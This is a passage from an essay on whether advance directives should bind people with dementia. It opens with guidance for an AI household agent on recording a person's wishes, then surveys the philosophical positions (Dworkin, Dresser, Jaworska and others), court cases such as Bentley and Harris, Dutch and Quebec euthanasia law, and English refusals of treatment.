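The agent should record its interpretation on a separate line, so that nobody later mistakes its guess for something Ruth said. Otherwise, the next model might treat the guess as evidence, base another guess on it, and gradually replace her views with its own. Any prediction should stay out of the record of her values unless she has seen and approved it.

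When Ruth changes her mind, the agent should add a new dated entry and keep the old one, so that it is clear whether she held a view for thirty years or only during one bad week. She should be able to remove material she no longer stands by. Earp and colleagues would similarly honour a request to leave old social media posts out of a predictor's training data.

Ordinary forms ask mostly about treatment. An agent that also runs someone's household needs answers to questions that the forms tend to leave out:

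- If you later ask for something you have ruled out, should I follow what you say then or what you say now? Is your answer the same for chicken as for surgery?
- Whom may I tell if your memory gets worse, and how bad should it be before I tell them? Is there anyone who must not find out?
- If the truth would upset you and you would soon forget it, may I say something untrue, or leave a mistake uncorrected?
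- Which decisions should your daughter make even if she disagrees with this record?
- May your family read our conversations, or only the entries you have approved?

The agent should ask these questions on different days and use concrete cases. Most people will quickly say no to "May I lie to you?", but Ruth may answer differently if the agent asks what to say when she has forgotten that her husband is dead and wants to know when he will be home. If she would rather not answer, the agent should note that she declined, so that nobody later assumes it forgot to ask.

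## Do earlier wishes bind the person one has become?

Suppose Ruth, while she is well, tells the agent to follow what she says now over anything she asks for later. Philosophers disagree about how much authority that instruction has. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought a person's earlier decision should take priority even if a contented woman would die as a result. Most of his critics would follow a person's present wishes for as long as she can still care about things, and some would still follow them after that.

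### Margo

The neurosurgeon Andrew Firlik met a woman called Margo when he was a medical student. Carter (2022) writes in *Advance Directives* that Margo had Alzheimer's disease, painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order and did not seem to remember people's names. Firlik called her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known, though he had not expected someone living like this to be happy.

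In his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo had signed a directive years earlier refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now needed such treatment. He concluded that her carers would owe it to her to let her die, both out of respect for her autonomy and for her own good.

### Dworkin's argument from autonomy

We let competent people make decisions that are bad for them, and a common explanation is that people usually know their own interests best. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) argues that this can't be the main reason, because we also let people act against what they themselves believe is good for them. For example, we let people smoke even if they wish they didn't, and we let patients refuse treatment so that someone else can have it.

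His own answer, which he called the integrity view, was that autonomy lets people shape their lives by their own character and convictions. It explains why a Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion and die, even if everyone else in the hospital thinks that is a terrible mistake.

On the integrity view, people have a right to autonomy only while they can direct their lives by some coherent set of values. Someone with mild dementia often can, if their choices are about as stable and consistent as other people's, but someone whose wishes keep contradicting each other can't. Dworkin's test is about this general ability, whereas English law tests capacity one decision at a time. So Ruth could have the legal capacity to choose her supper and still fail Dworkin's test.

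Once she fails it, Dworkin would go back to the last decision she made while she could pass it. But autonomy normally protects what someone wants now, so he had to explain why an old decision should beat a present wish. He imagined a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood and then needs it:

- The man is lucid but afraid of dying, and begs for the blood. Dworkin would give it to him, even if everyone were sure that he would be appalled tomorrow.
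- The accident has also deranged the man, and in that state he begs for the blood. He will recover his mind and be appalled. Dworkin would withhold it.

Dworkin compared two Jehovah's Witnesses who refused blood transfusions in advance but now ask for one. Both will regret receiving it, but only one is still mentally competent. He concluded that a later wish cancels an earlier decision only if the person is still capable of autonomy. In his view, a person with severe dementia isn't, so the directive stands.

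The comparison shows that mental state matters, but not that regret is irrelevant, because both men will feel regret. Margo will never recover and be appalled, so her case lacks a feature that may largely explain the judgment about the Witness. Carter would also refuse the deranged man his transfusion, but only because the derangement will pass. Dworkin's remaining support is the integrity view itself, which holds that people refuse treatment in advance because they think a long dementia would spoil the character of their whole life, and that respecting their autonomy means letting them prevent that.

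Dworkin admitted that the conclusion was austere. It would mean refusing life-prolonging care to a patient who pleads for it, because of a document they signed years before. He allowed that people might be unable to refuse, and might have other good reasons for providing the care, but thought that providing it would still violate the patient's autonomy.

Dworkin also held that precedent autonomy requires an actual past decision that considered the patient's present circumstances. A preference predictor's output therefore lacks the authority of such a decision, however accurate it is. Dworkin would count it only as evidence about the patient's best interests. He thought that most people with dementia had never made a decision of the kind precedent autonomy requires.

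### Critical and experiential interests

Dworkin argues that letting Margo die is also good for her. His argument depends on a distinction between experiential and critical interests. Experiential interests concern how life feels, and include enjoying a meal and not being bored. Critical interests concern how one's life goes by one's own standards, and include having children who do well, being honest, and not ending up as a burden.

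Experiential interests expire, so a woman who loved playing with dolls at six gains nothing from being given a doll at sixty. Critical interests can outlast the person's awareness of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Dworkin's example of a sailor who cared about his beautiful wooden boat. It makes sense to preserve the boat for his sake even after he has died.

Margo's pleasure in her painting is an experiential interest. She can no longer think about her life as a whole, so she has no present opinion about her critical interests, but Dworkin held that she still has them and that they remain her most important ones. Her directive is the best evidence of what they are. If she thought that years of dementia would be a degrading end to her life, her carers serve her by shortening those years, however much she enjoys them.

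Byers (2020), in *Eudaimonia and well-being*, finds an old idea in this argument, that living well depends on how a whole life turns out. People who share this idea will find Dworkin's view much less strange than people who think well-being depends on how each day goes.

### Dresser and the patient in the room

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser has opposed this view since 1986. She objects mainly that a decision can affect only the present and the future, so a surrogate has to choose for the patient who exists now. It may be sad that an earlier wish goes unfulfilled, but nobody can do anything for the person who held it. *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995), her direct reply to Dworkin, argues that carers should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy life and take part in it.

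Dworkin answers with the example of the sailor's boat, which suggests that we can serve an interest someone held in the past. Most people believe something like this when they carry out a dead person's will. The answer seems right as far as it goes, but it establishes only that Margo's old interest still counts for something, and leaves open whether it outweighs her present one. When we preserve the sailor's boat, we don't have to weigh the sailor's past interest against a living person's.

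Dresser also doubts that people's interests divide so neatly. Many of us live day to day, without a plan for our lives as a whole, and it is often hard to separate our projects from the enjoyment we get from them.

Dresser's other objection is that people planning ahead know too little about life with dementia. *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (Dresser, 2018) cites research showing that people overestimate how much illness and injury will reduce their well-being. Many people adapt to a new disability and enjoy life more than outsiders expect, and medical experts and caregivers say people with dementia often adapt too. Dresser wants people who are planning ahead to read what people living with dementia have written about it, the good parts as well as the bad.

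The strength of this objection depends on why the person signed. If Margo refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, she was wrong about the facts, and her directive loses much of its force. If she refused it because she found the idea of becoming contented and forgetful degrading, her happiness doesn't show that she was mistaken. Someone reading her directive would need to know her reason, and most forms have no question about it.

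Dresser (2004) acknowledges in *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients* that focusing on the present patient requires healthy people to judge how good a very impaired person's life is, and that they may undervalue it. A strict version of this standard counts only what the patient feels, such as pain or pleasure. A looser version also counts things a reasonable person would care about, such as dignity, and could allow carers to stop treating someone who is comfortable because other people find their life humiliating. The strict version avoids that, but critics object that it would keep many barely conscious patients alive in a condition few people would choose.

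### Jaworska and the capacity to value

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska thinks Dworkin underestimates people with dementia. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, she argues that they can still form critical interests and still have the capacity for autonomy.

Jaworska separates two abilities that Dworkin treats as one, holding a value and being able to act on it. Alzheimer's often destroys the ability to act on values first, because short-term memory fails. A woman in the middle stages may care deeply about her family and still be too confused to call them. Jaworska thinks a person's authority over their own life comes from the ability to value, and that a surrogate can work out how to act on those values.

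Valuing something is more than wanting it. According to Carter, Jaworska gives three marks of a value: people think they are right to hold it, they connect it with their self-worth, and they think it matters even if they will never experience the result. Ruth may simply want a hot bath. But she values her daughter's happiness if she thinks she is right to want it, would be ashamed not to, and would want it even if she were never going to find out about it. People can meet all three conditions without any view of their life as a whole.

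A follower of Dworkin could reply that these values aren't genuine because dementia alters the mind. Someone who announces new convictions under a hallucinogenic drug, for example, wouldn't want to be held to them next week. Carter suggests this reply on Dworkin's behalf but thinks it fails, because people's characters change throughout their lives. At eighteen Carter was a singer and songwriter in a band, certain that life would be incomplete without a career in music, and giving up that belief later wasn't a betrayal. If a life keeps its integrity as long as we can trace how each change came about, dementia is one more such change and doesn't destroy that integrity. If integrity requires keeping the same values throughout, hardly anyone has it, and it isn't clear that people should try to.

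Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, considers a patient who falls between Dworkin's categories. The patient has lost much of her memory and any sense of her life as a whole, and may form no new values, but she cares about some things in a way that goes beyond enjoying them. Dworkin assumed, in arguing about what is good for people with dementia, that only their earlier opinions were left to consult, which isn't true of this patient.

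### Shiffrin and the exercise of will

Seana Shiffrin would respect the choices of people with even less capacity. She argues that one reason to respect autonomy is that it lets people control their own experience by choosing. A woman who can no longer explain or even hold a value can still choose the blue cardigan or refuse to get into the bath. If others overrule every such choice, she loses something that matters to her now, so her present wishes deserve protection even without reasoning behind them.

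Dworkin's defenders can grant that this has some importance and still insist that a will expressing a person's values has far more. That reply seems strongest for major choices. Few people would give a woman's dislike of a needle the same weight as her considered refusal of an operation. For small choices, such as which cardigan to wear, Shiffrin's point is hard to resist. *Advance decisions in dementia* similarly argues against Dworkin that people with dementia keep some right to make their own decisions, because doing so gives them a sense of liberty.

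Bromwich offers a way to keep both points. People who can value things can change what others owe them, for instance by giving permission. Protection from being overruled for their own good also requires the ability to be responsible for their actions. The paper opens with Donna Rayhons, who had severe Alzheimer's and was always pleased to see her husband. On this account, a person like her can still make decisions that others must respect, but those around her may step in to protect her from harm. Ruth could then give the agent new permissions, but she could not order it to stand by while she hurts herself.

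### Is it still the same person?

Everything so far assumes that the Margo who signed and the Margo who paints are the same person. *It changes your mind*, an article about gender and dementia, uses butterflies to explain what "same" means here. Two butterflies with identical markings are still two animals, but a caterpillar is the same animal as the butterfly it turns into, even though they look nothing alike. Philosophers call this kind of sameness numerical identity.

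On one influential theory, often associated with the philosopher Derek Parfit, being the same person over time depends on psychological continuity, meaning links of memory, character and intention. If dementia destroys enough of those links, the woman who signed the directive no longer exists, and the patient is someone new. The directive is then an order from one person about whether another may live. Dresser raised this possibility in 1986. Dworkin believed that identity survives even the most serious dementia, but conceded that if he was wrong, he would have to abandon many of his conclusions.

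The theory has awkward consequences outside medicine. If Ruth ceased to exist, her pension and power of attorney would end, her house would go to her heirs, and her daughter would be caring for a stranger. There would also be no particular day on which this happened, since dementia breaks the links gradually. *Navigating Dementia and Delirium*, which compares the two conditions, calls personal identity the most challenging argument against directives in dementia. Delirium helps to test the theory, because a delirious man may be almost as cut off from his past as someone with dementia, yet nobody thinks he is a different person until he recovers.

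Some philosophers accept for the sake of argument that identity is lost, but still defend directives. Buchanan (1988), in *Advance directives and the personal identity problem*, argues that severe dementia destroys some of the preconditions for being a person. In that case, there is no new person whose rights the directive could violate.

Buchanan and Brock (1990), in *Advance directives, personhood, and personal identity*, argue that if the later patient is a different individual but still a person, the earlier one has no right to run her life. If the later patient is no longer a person, they think the earlier one has "something like a property right" over this successor, comparable to the right to decide what happens to one's corpse. Persad (2019), in *Advance directives, personal identity, and the body*, defends the related view that directives rest on posthumous rights over one's own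 body.

But people may have their bodies buried, cremated or dissected after death in large part because a corpse feels nothing. The successor in Buchanan and Brock's case is conscious and may be enjoying the garden. The law stops people from letting a dog suffer even if they own it, and any right Ruth has over a conscious successor would surely have similar limits.

David DeGrazia questions whether the property right is needed. The claim that losing personhood ends one's existence assumes that we are essentially persons. We might instead be essentially conscious minds, which can survive the loss of a person's abilities. In that case Margo still exists, and the directive is her own. A change drastic enough to end personhood might also break the psychological links, so his argument doesn't prove that she survives. But anyone who claims that the links are broken has to argue for it.

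Jeff McMahan accepts that the same individual persists but denies that this settles much. He thinks the special concern each of us has for our own future should weaken as our psychological connection to that future weakens. Ruth at 66 would have rather little reason for this kind of concern about a later Ruth who remembers nothing of her. By the same reasoning, one Ruth's interests carry over to the other only in weakened form, and conflicts between their interests begin to look like conflicts between two separate people.

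That argument supports following present wishes while the patient is still a person. Once she is no longer a person, McMahan sides with the earlier self, whose interests belong to the longer, more unified and rational part of the life. Ott (2009) observes in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* that McMahan and Dworkin thus reach remarkably similar conclusions from different starting points. McMahan's conclusion also depends on the claim that a severely demented patient has no strong interest in continuing to live, which Margo's case makes hard to believe.

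DeGrazia has suggested that the earlier person's concern for her later self can be stronger if she sees the years of dementia as a real part of her own life story. But this concern is supposed to be rationally required, and people can't normally create a rational requirement by how they tell their story.

### Weighing how much is at stake

Jaworska's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the subject ends with her own proposal for patients who may no longer be persons. She accepts that the earlier person's strong interests may override trivial present ones. When the present interest is substantial, she would compare how serious the two interests are.

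A woman might once have had a mild preference to die if she got dementia, because she didn't want to complicate things with relatives she didn't much like. Her present interest in living easily outweighs that. The standard case is harder, since Margo's wish to protect the story of her life is serious. Jaworska still sides with the present Margo. She argues that a few years of decline at the end can do only limited damage to a life that went well, whereas survival is vital to the woman now living, who still has a stake in it.

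This is the most sensible approach to the late stage, though it has no agreed scale. A scientist who had built her life around her intellect might say that Jaworska does not understand how much damage those years would do. Someone would have to judge between them, and relatives' judgments tend to reflect their own wishes.

Carter takes another middle position, in which a directive stands unless the person's settled disposition has changed. Carter asks surrogates to imagine the patient as she is now, with dementia but able to reflect, and to consider whether she would disown her present wish. Because Margo was so constantly content, Carter concludes that she would disown the directive.

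Under this method, part of a directive can still apply. Suppose Margo had refused resuscitation because she didn't want to live with dementia any longer than necessary. That reason no longer reflects her. But suppose she had also written that resuscitation rarely works on frail people and that she didn't want anyone to hurt her for so little benefit. Nothing suggests that she has stopped minding pain, so doctors should respect the refusal.

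The weak point is the reflection that surrogates must imagine for the patient. If they add too much, they restore the values of the woman who signed the directive, and if they add too little, they only record what the patient enjoys now. Carter accepts that a reflective Margo might conceivably start worrying about the shape of her life again, but sets this aside because nothing in her behaviour suggests that she would. That is reasonable for Margo, but it would be less convincing for someone who is content on most days and ashamed on others.

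### Recent work

In *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* (2020), Walsh writes that the standard view among philosophers gives decisive weight to what people wanted at the onset of dementia, while clinicians tend to follow what patients want afterwards. Walsh thinks the clinicians are closer to the truth, because dementia transforms how people think, and someone who hasn't been through the change is badly placed to judge it.

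Vulliermet and Kenis (2024), in *That was just your life*, argue that whether earlier wishes bind a person with dementia depends on how people understand and represent the condition. The directive looks like her final decision if dementia destroys the person she was, but more like a record of what she used to want if she is still there and has changed.

*Dementia Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, June 2026) proposes planning end-of-life care around a person's legacy rather than autonomy alone, which becomes harder to define as people depend more on their carers. Legacy resembles a critical interest, since other people can look after it when the person no longer can. The proposal may help families find out what mattered to someone, but they would still have to decide what to do if serving the legacy meant withholding something the person enjoys.

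Another approach treats autonomy as something people share. Chellapilla, writing for the Penn Memory Center, describes an essay in which David Lyreskog, Saskia Nagel and Jason Karlawish argue that as dementia advances, a patient's autonomy comes to involve their carers, who should interpret the directive together with the patient. They point out that people with severe dementia sometimes have spells of unexpected clarity, and ask who would recognise one if nobody close to the patient were there. Their account works well for families who act in the patient's interest, but it could also give a say over the directive to relatives with a conflict of interest, such as a son who wants his mother's house.

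*New VSED Advance Directive* defends directives that ask carers to stop giving food and drink in late dementia (VSED stands for voluntarily stopping eating and drinking). It argues that a patient who then reaches for a spoon hasn't cancelled her directive, because people can revoke a document only if they understand what they are revoking. It also argues that she hasn't changed her mind, because that would take a new attitude to surviving into advanced dementia, and she has shown only that she wants food.

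Both points seem correct, and Dresser could accept them. She thinks that withholding food from someone who wants it harms that person, whether or not the directive is still valid. She never claimed that the patient had revoked it.

### Ruth asks for sausages

Suppose Ruth is now 75. She gave up meat decades ago because she thought killing animals was wrong, and she told the agent to keep her vegetarian if she ever developed dementia. She has since forgotten all this. She had sausages at a day centre, and now she cheerfully asks the agent for them most mornings. She can't grasp that they come from pigs, so she lacks capacity even for this decision. If she understood this and still wanted them, she would have changed her mind, and the agent should order them.

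The table applies each position to two stages, treating someone who can still value things as a person.

| Position | While Ruth still values some things | When she no longer does |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Keep her vegetarian, if she can't run her life by a coherent set of values | Keep her vegetarian |
| Dresser | Order sausages | Order sausages |
| Jaworska | Order sausages, unless she still cares about animals | Weigh the two interests, and probably keep her vegetarian |
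| Shiffrin | Order sausages | Order sausages while she can still choose |
| Carter | Order sausages if her wish is settled | Order sausages if her wish is settled |
| Buchanan and Brock | Order sausages if she is now a different person; otherwise her instruction still counts | Keep her vegetarian |
| McMahan | Order sausages | Keep her vegetarian |

DeGrazia isn't in the table because his argument removes an objection to directives and doesn't choose between these answers.

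Jaworska's exception is the one an agent is most likely to miss. Ruth may have forgotten the word "vegetarian" and still cry over a dead bird on the lawn. In that case she holds the value but can't connect it with her breakfast. If she asked for pork, an agent that followed only her requests would order it, but a surrogate who respects her would make the connection for her.

### Ruth refuses an antibiotic

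Ruth said at 71 that she would go to hospital for pneumonia. Suppose she had instead signed a refusal of all antibiotics from the moderate stage of dementia onwards, because she thought a long decline would be a degrading end to her life. She now has a chest infection that a week of tablets would probably cure. She is enjoying the spring, and takes tablets without complaint if they come with jam.

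| Position | While Ruth still values some things | When she no longer does |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Withhold, if she can't run her life by a coherent set of values | Withhold |
| Dresser | Give | Give while she enjoys life; withholding may be acceptable if she is barely conscious |
| Jaworska | Give | Weigh the two interests, and give while she enjoys life |
| Shiffrin | Give, since she takes it willingly | Give, since she takes it willingly |
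| Carter | Give, unless she refused for a reason she still holds | Give, unless she refused for a reason she still holds |
| Buchanan and Brock | Give if she is now a different person; otherwise her refusal still counts | Withhold |
| McMahan | Give | Withhold |

In the late stage, Jaworska's answer reverses, because survival matters enough to override the wish for a dignified ending, whereas the pleasure of a sausage was too small to override a lifelong conviction. Carter's answer now depends on why Ruth refused antibiotics. Her actual reason no longer applies to her, but it still would if she had refused because antibiotics made her violently sick. Dresser gives the present Ruth what she wants in both cases. In 2004 Dresser argued, for example, that families should not be allowed to refuse oral antibiotics for a patient with mild dementia who enjoys many activities. She thought major surgery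 or chemotherapy in moderate dementia was a much closer call, because the patient may not understand why others are causing her discomfort.

The other answers stay the same, because those philosophers decide whose wishes have authority before they ask what is at stake. Most people's reactions probably do depend on the stakes. Dworkin's answer is easy to accept about breakfast, when Ruth loses a small pleasure she will have forgotten by lunch, and much harder to accept about the tablets. That difference is some evidence that the stakes matter in their own right. McMahan might also have to change his answer if he agreed that a cheerful woman has a strong interest in living.

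### Where the positions agree

Even Dworkin accepts that losing capacity for a particular decision does not let a person's earlier wishes override her current ones. Someone with mild dementia whose choices are coherent is still entitled to run her own life, and an agent that held her to her old instructions would be wrong on every view described here.

In the middle stages of dementia, most positions other than Dworkin's let Ruth's present wishes govern while she can still value things, although Buchanan and Brock would do so only if she had become someone else. Dworkin disagrees most clearly. People with dementia can usually still care about something long after they can no longer manage their affairs, so the majority view covers years of ordinary requests. The hardest conflicts come late and concern grave matters, mostly whether to keep someone alive.

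Small matters also leave room for compromise. The agent could order vegetarian sausages. If Ruth likes them, she gets a breakfast that respects her old conviction, and hardly any of these philosophers would have reason to object. The agent shouldn't tell her that they are pork. If she pushes them away every morning and shows no sign of minding about animals, her daughter, who holds the power of attorney, should review the old instruction and a record of the recent mornings, then decide. The daughter could reasonably choose pork.

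A company that builds one of these theories into its agent would settle the question for millions of users who have never heard of the theory. Asking each user in advance is better, but it doesn't resolve the dispute. If Ruth says at 66 that her earlier wishes should always be followed, that statement is itself an earlier wish. Dworkin would treat it as binding, and Dresser would treat it as useful information about a woman who didn't yet know what she would be like.

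The agent does not get to decide whether Ruth receives the antibiotic, but it should give the doctor her signed refusal, her reason for it, and an honest description of how she has been spending her days. In England, a valid refusal would bind the doctor whichever philosopher is right, but the courts have sometimes had to decide whether a patient's later behaviour had invalidated it.

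## What happened when a written directive met a patient who seemed to want otherwise?

In the two best-known cases about food, carers kept spoon-feeding women with advanced dementia who, according to their families, had refused this in writing. In the best-known euthanasia case, Dutch courts cleared a doctor who had relied on a directive, although the patient sat up during the injection. All three disputes depended partly on how to interpret a movement or a few words from a patient who could no longer explain them.

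### Margot Bentley

Margot Bentley was a Canadian nurse who had looked after people with dementia. In 1991 she signed a statement asking to be allowed to die if she had no reasonable prospect of recovering from extreme disability. It included the words "no nourishment or liquids". When the Court of Appeal for British Columbia decided *Bentley v. Maplewood Seniors Care Society* in 2015, she was 83 and in the last stage of Alzheimer's. She had not spoken since 2010 and seemed to recognise nobody.

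At meals, staff at her care home touched a spoon or glass to her lower lip. If she opened her mouth, they fed her. If she kept it closed after a couple of attempts, they stopped. In 2013 her family asked a court to stop the feeding, knowing that she would then die within weeks.

The trial judge refused. Adults in British Columbia are presumed capable of making decisions about their care, and he found that the family had not rebutted this presumption. He thought it significant that she preferred certain flavours and ate more at some times than others, wasn't persuaded that opening her mouth was "a mere reflex", and concluded that she was consenting.

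He also explained why the family would have lost anyway. The words about nourishment came after a sentence refusing "artificial means" and "heroic measures", so she had probably meant feeding tubes. In a second statement, which her husband found in 2011, she refused tube feeding but not food by mouth. Under the province's law, spoon-feeding was also personal care, which an advance directive can't cover.

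The family appealed only on whether holding the spoon to Mrs Bentley's lips was battery (unlawful touching), and they lost. Madam Justice Newbury wrote that courts will try to follow a patient's wishes in the "here and now", even when those wishes conflict with an earlier directive, whether or not that directive was clear. Mrs Bentley died in 2016.

The finding that she had capacity is hard to accept. Her preference for some flavours is decent evidence that she was doing more than swallowing by reflex, but not that she understood what would happen if she stopped eating. The judge's reading of the 1991 statement better supports the result.

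### Nora Harris

Doctors diagnosed Nora Harris, an Oregon librarian, with Alzheimer's in 2009, when she was 56. Two months later she signed a directive that specifically covered tube and intravenous feeding, according to iNFOnews' *Oregon orders woman spoon-fed despite advanced directive*. Her husband Bill said she had meant to refuse spoon-feeding too.

Harris described what followed in testimony to state legislators (Harris 2017, *Hearing Advance Directive SB494*). She weighed over 160 pounds when she entered a care home in 2013 and about 90 in 2016, when she was in a hospice programme. Then she began to gain weight. He found out that staff were spoon-feeding her. A state ombudsman had told the home that the rules required it.

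Mrs Harris's husband went to court in July 2016. Their daughter and friends testified that she wouldn't have wanted the feeding. Mrs Harris's court-appointed lawyer argued that she had changed her mind, because she now accepted food. The judge said she didn't doubt that Mrs Harris would hate the position she was in, but held that the state's rules required the feeding to continue.

As Bill Harris understood those rules, his wife could refuse food only by turning her head, spitting it out or keeping her mouth shut. A vice president of the Alzheimer's Association told KFF Health News (*Despite Advance Directive, Dementia Patient Denied Last Wish, Says Spouse*) that it is hard to know whether someone with dementia is acting out of reflex or desire. The lawyer's argument was also selective. Mrs Harris had lost weight when she had to manage finger food herself, and nobody took that as a wish to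 stop eating. It would have been poor evidence of one, since she had forgotten how to eat, but her open mouth wasn't much better evidence that she wanted food.

Clearer wording might not have helped her. The ombudsman said the directive wasn't specific enough, but in 2017 a state official wrote that an Oregon directive couldn't include instructions about spoon-feeding, because the law didn't count it as health care. She died that October. In *Advance Directive vs. Oregon Law* (2018), her husband said that staff were still trying to feed her six days before her death, when she could no longer swallow.

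People have since written directives that explicitly refuse hand-feeding, but they can't count on carers to follow them. *The Limits of Advance Directives in Maintaining Autonomy* (Kollisch, Santulli and Bernat, 2021) found no American law that required carers to withhold food by mouth, and reported that nursing homes' lawyers routinely advise against withholding it. The paper also describes a form, the Dartmouth Dementia Directive, that at least lets people state whether carers should follow it even if they later say or do something that conflicts with it.

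### The Dutch euthanasia of 2016

Dutch law lets a doctor end the life of a patient who has asked for this and is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. A written request can replace a spoken one if the patient later loses capacity.

*First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2019) describes a woman who signed a written request for euthanasia after her Alzheimer's diagnosis in 2012. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home. In the 2015 version of the request, she asked for euthanasia "when I think the time is right" and wrote that she did not want to live in a home for people with dementia.

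She lost capacity for this decision in early 2016 and moved into a nursing home. She roamed the corridors day and night, hammered on doors until her hands hurt, and said up to twenty times a day that she wanted to die. Two independent doctors agreed that her case met the legal conditions. In April the nursing home doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, to avoid confusion and resistance. When she sat up during the injection, her family held her down and the doctor finished giving it.

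The bodies that reviewed the case disagreed:

- **The euthanasia review committee** found that the doctor had broken the rules. The woman might have meant to choose the moment herself, and the doctor should have treated her sitting up as possible resistance and reconsidered.
- **The medical disciplinary court** gave the doctor a warning. It thought the request was too ambiguous and that she should have tried to discuss the euthanasia with the patient, even if the patient might not have understood.
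- **The criminal court** acquitted her in 2019. The woman had explained her wishes repeatedly to her family doctor, husband and daughter, which made the request clear in context. Someone who can't understand euthanasia can't confirm a request for it.

In April 2020 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) agreed with the criminal court. It also annulled the disciplinary sanction, according to DutchNews.nl (2020). The written request must specifically cover advanced dementia, but doctors may interpret it in the light of other evidence. They can't carry out the request if the patient's words or behaviour show that her condition doesn't match the one she described. They may give a sedative beforehand if they expect irrational or unpredictable behaviour.

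Those last two rules are in tension, because a sedated patient is less able to show that she objects. The sedative is defensible if the doctor has watched the patient for weeks, since flinching from a needle is weak evidence of whether someone wants to live. But if she would have resisted for a better reason, the sedative keeps anyone from finding out.

The ruling doesn't allow euthanasia for a contented patient like Dworkin's Margo, because she isn't suffering. Asscher and van de Vathorst think doctors morally ought to follow her written request even then. Before the trial, 220 Dutch doctors placed a newspaper advertisement saying they would never perform euthanasia on someone who was unaware of it.

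### Newer laws and figures

Cases like this are still rare. Dutch doctors reported 499 cases of euthanasia for dementia in 2025, and 492 of those patients still had capacity, according to the Dutch health ministry's *Aanbieding RTE jaarverslag 2025* (Ministerie van VWS, 2026). That year the review committees assessed 11 cases in which the patient had advanced dementia and the doctor relied on a written request, including four cases from 2024.

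The RTE committees' annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), states that the patient must be in the situation she described in her directive, and that the doctor must also be able to tell from her consistent behaviour that she is suffering unbearably. In one case the committees approved, the doctor visited a woman six times in two months. She wandered the corridors looking for something she couldn't find, cried out in despair, and got no relief from medication. Nothing she said or did suggested that she objected.

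Quebec has accepted advance requests for assisted dying since 30 October 2024. A person with an illness such as Alzheimer's makes the request while they still have capacity and describes the symptoms that should trigger assisted dying. Later, two professionals must confirm that those symptoms are present and that the person appears to be suffering unbearably. They must respect any refusal the person shows. Canada's Criminal Code had not been changed to allow such requests, so Quebec's prosecution service said it would not charge doctors who followed the provincial law.

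The Criminal Code does have a rule for a narrower group of people, those already approved for assisted dying who lose capacity shortly before the planned date. The doctor must stop if the patient refuses or resists by words, sounds or gestures, but involuntary responses to contact don't count. This rule addresses the problem of the Dutch patient who sat up, though the doctor must still judge during the procedure whether a movement is involuntary.

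American laws on assisted dying exclude nearly everyone with dementia. Patients must have capacity and be within six months of death, and people with dementia have usually lost capacity long before then. Thaddeus Pope and three co-authors explain this in *Four End-of-Life Options to Avoid Living with Advanced Dementia* (November 2026), an essay for the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute.

The first alternative the essay gives is stopping eating and drinking, which is legal in every state and requires no prognosis. One hospice reported on 20 patients with dementia who did this; all completed it and died within 4 to 23 days. But people have to do it while they still understand it, so they may give up years they would have enjoyed. Three of its authors have also proposed "minimal comfort feeding" for people with late-stage dementia, in which carers stop offering scheduled meals and give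 only enough food and drink to relieve signs of hunger or thirst. This depends even more than ordinary care on reading those signs correctly.

### English refusals of treatment

Sections 24 to 26 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* let adults with capacity refuse specified treatments in advance. A valid refusal that applies to the situation has the same force as one a patient with capacity makes at the time. It covers only treatment, so nobody can use it to refuse food by mouth. Ruth's instructions about meat and care homes also fall outside it, but count as wishes under the best-interests checklist.

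An advance refusal stops being valid if the person withdraws it while they have capacity, later gives an attorney authority over the same treatment, or has "done anything else clearly inconsistent" with the refusal remaining their fixed decision.

The leading example of inconsistent conduct is a 2003 case, decided before the Act. A young woman had signed a refusal of blood as a Jehovah's Witness, but had since become engaged to a Muslim man and promised to return to Islam, her childhood faith. Mr Justice Munby held that her refusal no longer stood.

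She had done all this with capacity. The law is far from settled on whether inconsistent conduct also counts after a person has lost capacity. The Act says that a person needs capacity to withdraw a refusal, but its clause on inconsistent conduct has no such condition. In a 2021 case about an 80-year-old Jehovah's Witness with dementia, Mr Justice Poole accepted that conduct after the loss of capacity could count. But he relied largely on earlier events, including a power of attorney the woman had given her children without mentioning her refusal of blood. If any cheerful remark were enough, a refusal would fail in the very situation the person wrote it for.

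A refusal also doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to think the person failed to anticipate something that would have changed their mind. Ruth's family could argue that she never expected to be happy with dementia. She could prevent that argument by writing, while she has capacity, that she knows she may be content and still refuses antibiotics. Her agent should ask her about this, because few people would think of it.

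Doctors who are unsure whether a valid and applicable refusal exists have good reason to treat. They aren't liable for treating unless they are satisfied that one does, and they can keep the patient alive while a court decides. If Ruth takes her tablets happily with jam, that probably isn't "clearly inconsistent" with her refusal, but a doctor might well have enough doubt to ask a judge.

### "I want to keep living"

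*Dilemmas in Implementing Advance Directives of Patients with Advanced Dementia* (Cantor, Choi and Young, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient, Lee, a former newspaper editor who refused in advance all life-saving treatment once she could no longer read and understand a newspaper. She now has pneumonia, enjoys music and television, and says "I want to keep living". Her daughter asks the doctors to withhold antibiotics.

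Cantor would withhold treatment from Lee because she no longer has the capacity to revoke her directive. He adds that if a patient like her had no directive and said "I would rather die", doctors wouldn't stop treating her on that basis, so a remark that she wants to live shouldn't decide the matter either. He cites a New York case in which a court allowed a malpractice claim against a doctor who gave an antibiotic to a patient with advanced dementia despite the patient's directive.

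Choi would give it. He argues that people can shape their lives without reflecting on them rationally, and that Lee's view of dementia may have come from stigma.

Cantor's comparison is his best argument, but the two remarks aren't quite alike. Doctors who ignore "I would rather die" do so because they think treatment is good for the patient as she is now. Anyone ignoring Lee couldn't give that reason and would have to rely entirely on the authority of her directive, which is the point in dispute.

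### Relationships and sex

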